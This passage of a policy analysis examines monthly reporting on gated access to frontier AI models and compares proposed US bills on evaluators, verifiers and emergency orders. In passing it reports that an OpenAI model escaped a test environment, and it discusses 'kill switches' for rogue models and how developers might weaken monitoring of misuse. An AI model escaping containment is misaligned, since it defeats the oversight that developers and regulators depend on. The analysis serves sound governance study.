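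A company must also lose something by withholding information. A customer who distrusts a silent seller can buy elsewhere, but California's Office of Emergency Services can't stop a developer from offering a model. A licensing authority could assume that a missing figure was bad and limit access until the company supplied it.

Without such pressure, companies choose what to reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but none of them would help a hospital that was refused access find out whether other hospitals received it.

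### Privacy, secrets and unread reports

The risk of exposing users, the usual objection to wider reporting, is a good reason not to copy conversations to a government server. A count of refused applications contains no conversations, but a small count can still identify someone. If a report lists one refused water company in Vermont, local people may be able to guess which one. The authority could receive exact figures and merge any group smaller than five before publishing.

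Trade secrets are a more serious worry for some disclosures than for others. Kwon and Casper accept that models and the methods for testing them are valuable secrets, and that reports can leak to competitors, but they note that other high-risk industries already give regulators confidential information under legal protection. Publishing the number of security teams a developer refused would not reveal how it trained its model. It might reveal how fast demand is growing, which matters to a company selling shares, but delaying publication by three months would address most of that concern.

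Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and restrict who may see the reports on internal use. These rules won't stop a hacker, so the safest protection is to leave dangerous details out of the reports. A monthly report doesn't need the names of licence holders or instructions for a jailbreak.

Without names, however, officials can't tell when an applicant refused by Anthropic has applied to OpenAI. Detecting this would take a separate register. Developers could use a shared secret key to turn each applicant's company registration number into a code, and send only the codes. A match would show the authority that two developers had dealt with the same applicant, and it could then ask them for the name. Someone who stole only the codes would learn little, but anyone who also had the key could recover the names by encoding every number in the company register, so developers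 would have to guard the key well.

Officials might also receive more reports than they can read. American banks file several million reports of suspicious activity each year. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank said that about 4% of its reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute represents banks, which want to file fewer reports, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. But *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, gives a convincing reason to expect the problem. When the fine for missing a suspicious transaction is high, banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything, and investigators can't find the cases that matter. A duty to forward every classifier alert would probably have the same result. If five developers each sent a monthly summary instead, officials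 would have 60 short documents to read a year.

The hardest objection is that a company can avoid reporting bad news by not looking for it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that investigates less will have less to report. In New York, the deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This stops a company from delaying a report by putting off its conclusion, but the company can still avoid learning enough to trigger the deadline.

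Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose can reduce testing. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller gains little by not testing. If the law forces sellers to publish every result, buyers can conclude from silence that the seller didn't test, and they have less reason to suspect a bad result. The remedy is to require testing too. For gated access, that means requiring a minimum level of monitoring, a statement in each report of how much use the developer monitored, and occasional outside checks.

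### A monthly report on gated access

A report that met these objections could fit on two pages. Each developer would complete one a month for each access tier, using common definitions so that officials could compare companies.

| Field | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Applications received, approved, refused and pending, with typical waiting times, by size and type of applicant | Do small hospitals wait longer than banks, or get in less often? |
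| 2. Reasons for refusal, in fixed categories | Are applicants failing on identity, on security or on something vaguer? |
| 3. Requests for review, and refusals reversed | How often does the developer find that it was wrong? |
| 4. Licences limited or withdrawn, by cause | Is the main danger fraud at admission, stolen logins or misuse by real customers? |
| 5. For each serious case, the time from first misuse to detection and from detection to cut-off, and who noticed it | Is the developer slow to see misuse or slow to act? |
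| 6. Share of use monitored, alerts raised, alerts that staff reviewed, and misuse confirmed | Did misuse fall, or did the developer look less? |

Suppose a developer decides 500 applications for its break-in testing tier in a month. It approves 80 of 100 large organisations but only 120 of 400 small ones. This looks like favouritism towards big customers, and the recorded reasons for refusal help to test that. If 210 of the 280 small organisations it refused had no background checks or poor account security, the public remedy may be to help them meet the conditions. Officials should read the files of the other 70, which were refused for their line of work or for "other" reasons. If they picked 30 of these files at random and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten of the 70 refusals were wrong.

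The sixth field is there because a single total can mislead. Suppose a developer monitors 90% of use one month and 30% the next, while the number of licence holders stays the same. Alerts could fall from 9,000 to 3,000 without any drop in misuse, because both figures imply about 10,000 alerts at full coverage. A developer that reported only the totals could claim that misuse had fallen by two-thirds.

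Officials would still be relying on the developer's own count of the misuse it caught. To check that count, they could open licensed accounts under cover and stage misuse against government-owned computers. The developer couldn't improve its result on these tests by monitoring less. If it caught 14 of 20 staged cases, its real detection rate for cases like these would probably be between 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it is better than any figure the public has now, and it would narrow with more tests.

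A team of three analysts to read the reports and two investigators to do the sampling and staged tests would cost about $1.75 million a year, at IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee. The team could tell Congress whether small defenders were being shut out, warn a developer that its rivals detected misuse sooner, and give a licensing authority evidence about each company's bias. It could not decide how to respond to a strange alert as it happened, because that takes immediate access to the conversations and an investigator who has seen hundreds of similar cases, which monthly forms cannot provide.

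New York might be able to try such a report without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets its new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and developers will pay the office's costs. Developers could object in court that reporting refused applicants has little to do with catastrophic risk. The office would have a stronger case if it began with withdrawn licences and detection times, which concern misuse directly.

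## How proposed US laws would divide the decision

Under a reporting rule in New York, officials would learn more about gated access but have no say in it. Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill.

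None of the four proposals is law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

The proposals would mainly regulate models rather than users. A regulator that can block a model takes part in the threshold decision, but the developer will still make the admission and supervision decisions unless the regulator attaches conditions about customers to its approval.

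### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the bill in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Like the July version, it relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' work.

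The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a company's duties under the July version would have increased with its size. The revision may differ on some terms.

| Developer | Who falls in this group | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new frontier model; incident reports |
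| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a group. A well-funded laboratory could therefore spend $5 billion on AI, sell almost nothing and avoid the framework and the audit. The computing threshold also leaves a gap, since Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below it. The July version would let the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

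The July bill's definition of an incident is better than California's. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Help with a cyber weapon could also count towards a catastrophic risk even when a human directed the attack, if that help was not publicly available elsewhere. If a criminal used the hospital's stolen login to cause a $2 billion power cut, the developer could no longer avoid reporting it just because a person directed the attack.

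The developer would still choose its users. Its safety framework has to cover deployment decisions, so it might describe how the developer vets applicants, but the summary contains no procedure for applicants the developer refuses.

### MONITOR, SAFE and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would supply the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, it would cover only the part that concerns releases, and the White House's reported role in approving the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need separate rules.

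The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would affect when the next threshold decision is made but not who gets access.

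The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would bring a company's losses closer to the public's when a model escapes a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. It might do less to discourage companies from granting access carelessly. If Anthropic licensed a fraudster who then used Mythos to attack a bank, Anthropic could argue that the rule did not apply because the model had done what its user intended.

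Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and run a strong security programme, according to a company spokesperson cited in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (AFP, in New Vision, 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today and could forestall stricter laws later.

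Making a release harder to block than it is today is not necessarily a fault, since the government can already issue orders like the one in June, which gave Anthropic no hearing and no conditions to meet. The July FRONTIER bill would also have restricted such orders but, unlike Anthropic's draft, it offered a new emergency power in exchange. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, so its draft should be judged by how well it would let them do that.

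| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer and independent evaluators |
| Before a release | The developer publishes a report (July version) | The government has to approve | The model has to meet government standards | The developer has to test |
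| Main way to stop a model | An emergency order (July version) | Refusal of approval | A block or an emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Arguably harder than today, in Hashim's view |

### Who has to prove what

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is poor. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so missing evidence hurts the developer, as with a new drug. Missing evidence favours the developer under the July FRONTIER bill, because the model goes on sale unless the Commerce Secretary can justify an emergency order. SAFE falls between the two, with standards to meet in advance and a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

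Under the July bill, the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if they found a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

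Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, about 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at July's rate.

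Under these rules, officials in the Fable 5 dispute would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless the danger was too imminent for that. Anthropic would have seen the government's reasons and known what it had to do to get the model back. On the public evidence, the flaw fell far short of the rules' threshold, because older models could produce the same code.

However, the rules might not have returned Fable to the market sooner. The two kinds of order could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding, and Fable was unavailable for 19. The hearing would therefore matter more than the time limits, but the summary gives no number of days for it, only the word "expedited".

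The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason. If the bill had been law in June, for instance, the administration could have said it was restricting Mythos because of suspected Chinese access, and relied on export controls as before.

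An emergency power has support in both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favoured a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

### Evaluators that the developer hires

Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. A very large developer would then retain a licensed verifier, which could see the company's unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge the company's safety framework, monitoring and protective measures. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to issue an order.

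The verifier would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because that is how the July bill defines acceptable protection. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about this because they weigh benefits and risks differently. The bill would leave much of that political judgement to a private firm unless the regulator set rules for weighing the two.

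Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers honest. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, arguing that no law can keep up with AI and that a competitive market of independent verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, would work better. But verifiers would compete for the developers' business. A verifier with two large clients would lose about half its income if one left because it was too strict.

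An experiment in India shows how serious this problem can be. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

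Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, so the same reform might achieve less for AI, but it would still be cheap to copy. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to developers, pay them from a levy and have CAISI repeat a random sample of their tests. The July bill has weaker protections. It forbids verifiers to misrepresent material facts and requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

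The 72-hour rule gives a verifier some protection from its client, since the verifier can say it had no choice under the law. But the 72 hours begin only when the verifier determines that the danger is imminent, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client could delay that determination by continuing to study the problem.

### The White House deadline for auditors

The White House has asked for outside auditors without waiting for Congress. In September, six companies promised at the White House to undergo independent audits. In October, the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim and colleagues report that by 4 December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

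The developers have less than a month to hire an auditor, which is only the first step towards an audit. No federal scheme yet exists for licensing auditors, and the July FRONTIER bill allowed six months just to write the rules for such a scheme. If developers can choose any firm and privately agree on its tasks, they may hire one that checks whether they followed their own safety framework but never looks at a refused application.

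For gated access, the auditor would need to see a sample of refusals, withdrawn licences and serious alerts, and report to someone other than the developer. Clayton's position could help with screening applicants, because the Director of National Intelligence oversees the agencies that may know whether an applicant is a front. However, an audit of a developer's safety would not by itself pass that knowledge on.

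### Evaluators inside the company

SAFE's embedded evaluators would be government employees, so a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. When a developer wanted to use a model internally or release it, the evaluators would test it inside the company, where they could examine it with and without its safeguards. They would compare the results with the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could then block the model if it seemed too dangerous.

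Testing before internal use would also help with the jurisdiction problem. Officials who work inside a company are much more likely to learn that it has a powerful unreleased model than officials who wait for a report. But they would still need to know that the company existed, and its staff could hide a project from them.

Evaluators would depend on the developer in other ways. They would probably run their tests on its computers and ask its engineers how the model works. The developer could slow them down by providing a broken version of a tool or answering questions late. Like resident nuclear inspectors, evaluators might also grow too close to the people they work beside.

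Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Suppose five developers each produced eight models or major versions a year, and testing each one took ten evaluators six weeks. That would take 2,400 person-weeks a year, or about 55 full-time evaluators, roughly twice as many people as CAISI employed for all its work in March. If CAISI had only half that many evaluators, it would have to delay models or run shorter tests.

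The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that an earlier plan for a federal gate would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. The plan relied on private assessors. The institute suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers and a private assessment industry would have to start from nothing. This argument favours SAFE's design over the other two, but only if Congress pays for the testers.

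Congress has not settled the funding. The summary of the July FRONTIER bill includes no budget for the new Under Secretary. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill's $20 million would not cover both CAISI's present work and 55 evaluators, who would cost about $19 million at $350,000 each.

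SAFE would also start slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about six months, so several more versions could appear before the evaluators started work. Some delay is reasonable because the government has to recruit people and write standards, but it could begin with cyber and biological tests, for which CAISI already has teams.

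### Too much discretion or too much power

Safety groups mostly worry that developers would keep too much control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations asked Congress to mandate independent audits and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. SAFE comes closest to meeting these demands, while FRONTIER has no binding federal standards.

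SAFE's sponsors agree with the letter on this point. Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy says more mildly that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a powerful system is widely used. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas and that only legislation could require every company to accept them.

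The opposite worry is that licensing protects the companies that already have a licence. A large developer can pay lawyers and testers while it waits for approval, but a start-up with a year's money in the bank may not survive a six-month wait. This objection is strongest against MONITOR, which makes approval a condition of release. It is weaker against FRONTIER, whose sponsors described the July version as risk-based in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version's most expensive duties fell only on companies that had spent at least $10 billion. This spares small companies the expense, but it also means that a small company with a dangerous model gets less scrutiny.

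Advance approval also makes political misuse easier. Under MONITOR, an official could punish a developer by leaving its application unanswered. A court can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but the developer would lose months of sales before it won the case. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the official would have to issue a written order, which a court could examine and Congress would see. The sponsors of SAFE also promise due process, but the protection it gives will depend on the deadlines and standards in the final text.

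None of this would stop favouritism in the choice of users. A president could still secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model, as in Conner's example, if officials informally influenced a developer's partner list. A law could require officials to make any request to admit or refuse a particular organisation in writing and disclose it later.

People also disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article about a different Senate proposal, argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. SAFE's sponsors reply that their proposal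 sets a minimum that states can build on.

The July FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, which supports that bill, points out that the bill generally preserved state authority over how people deploy and use AI. To require a monthly report on applicants refused gated access, New York might have had to argue that the report fell under deployment and use. The revised bill would leave more room for such a report.

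### The hospital's application under FRONTIER and SAFE

Suppose the hospital's four-person security team applies for Red Team Access to a new model so it can stage attacks on the hospital's own network. The team has no formal background checks, and one member uses a password that a criminal has stolen.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer doesn't need federal approval, so the hospital can apply on the day of release. Two weeks later, the developer refuses because the background checks are missing. The refusal may be too strict, since the hospital only wants to test its own systems, but the verifier has little reason to object. Its job is to judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and turning away a hospital doesn't increase that risk.

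The hospital completes the checks and gets its licence three months later. The criminal then gets into the team member's account and uses the model to break into six nearby clinics, causing $8 million of damage. Because the damage is far below $1 billion, the developer doesn't have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, and an emergency order would not be possible. The clinics depend on the developer's own investigators to notice the attack and close the account.

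Under SAFE, the hospital waits longer before it can apply. If the evaluators take six weeks, find a flaw in the safeguards and need another month for the repair and a second test, the model comes out ten weeks late. That delay may be worthwhile, because the flaw could have helped attackers who never applied for a licence. During the delay, a hospital that already had access to an older model would miss only the new model's added capabilities. A hospital without any licence would have neither model unless it could get a licence for the older one.

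After the release, the developer refuses the hospital on the same grounds as before. The evaluators have tested the model, but they could correct the refusal only if Congress also gave them the job of reviewing applicants.

When the criminal later takes over the account, the government has staff at the developer's offices. If they can see the classifier alerts, they can ask why the hospital's account is scanning six clinics and warn the clinics while the developer cuts off the account. But they may not learn about the attack until the clinics call the police if the law lets them see only the models.
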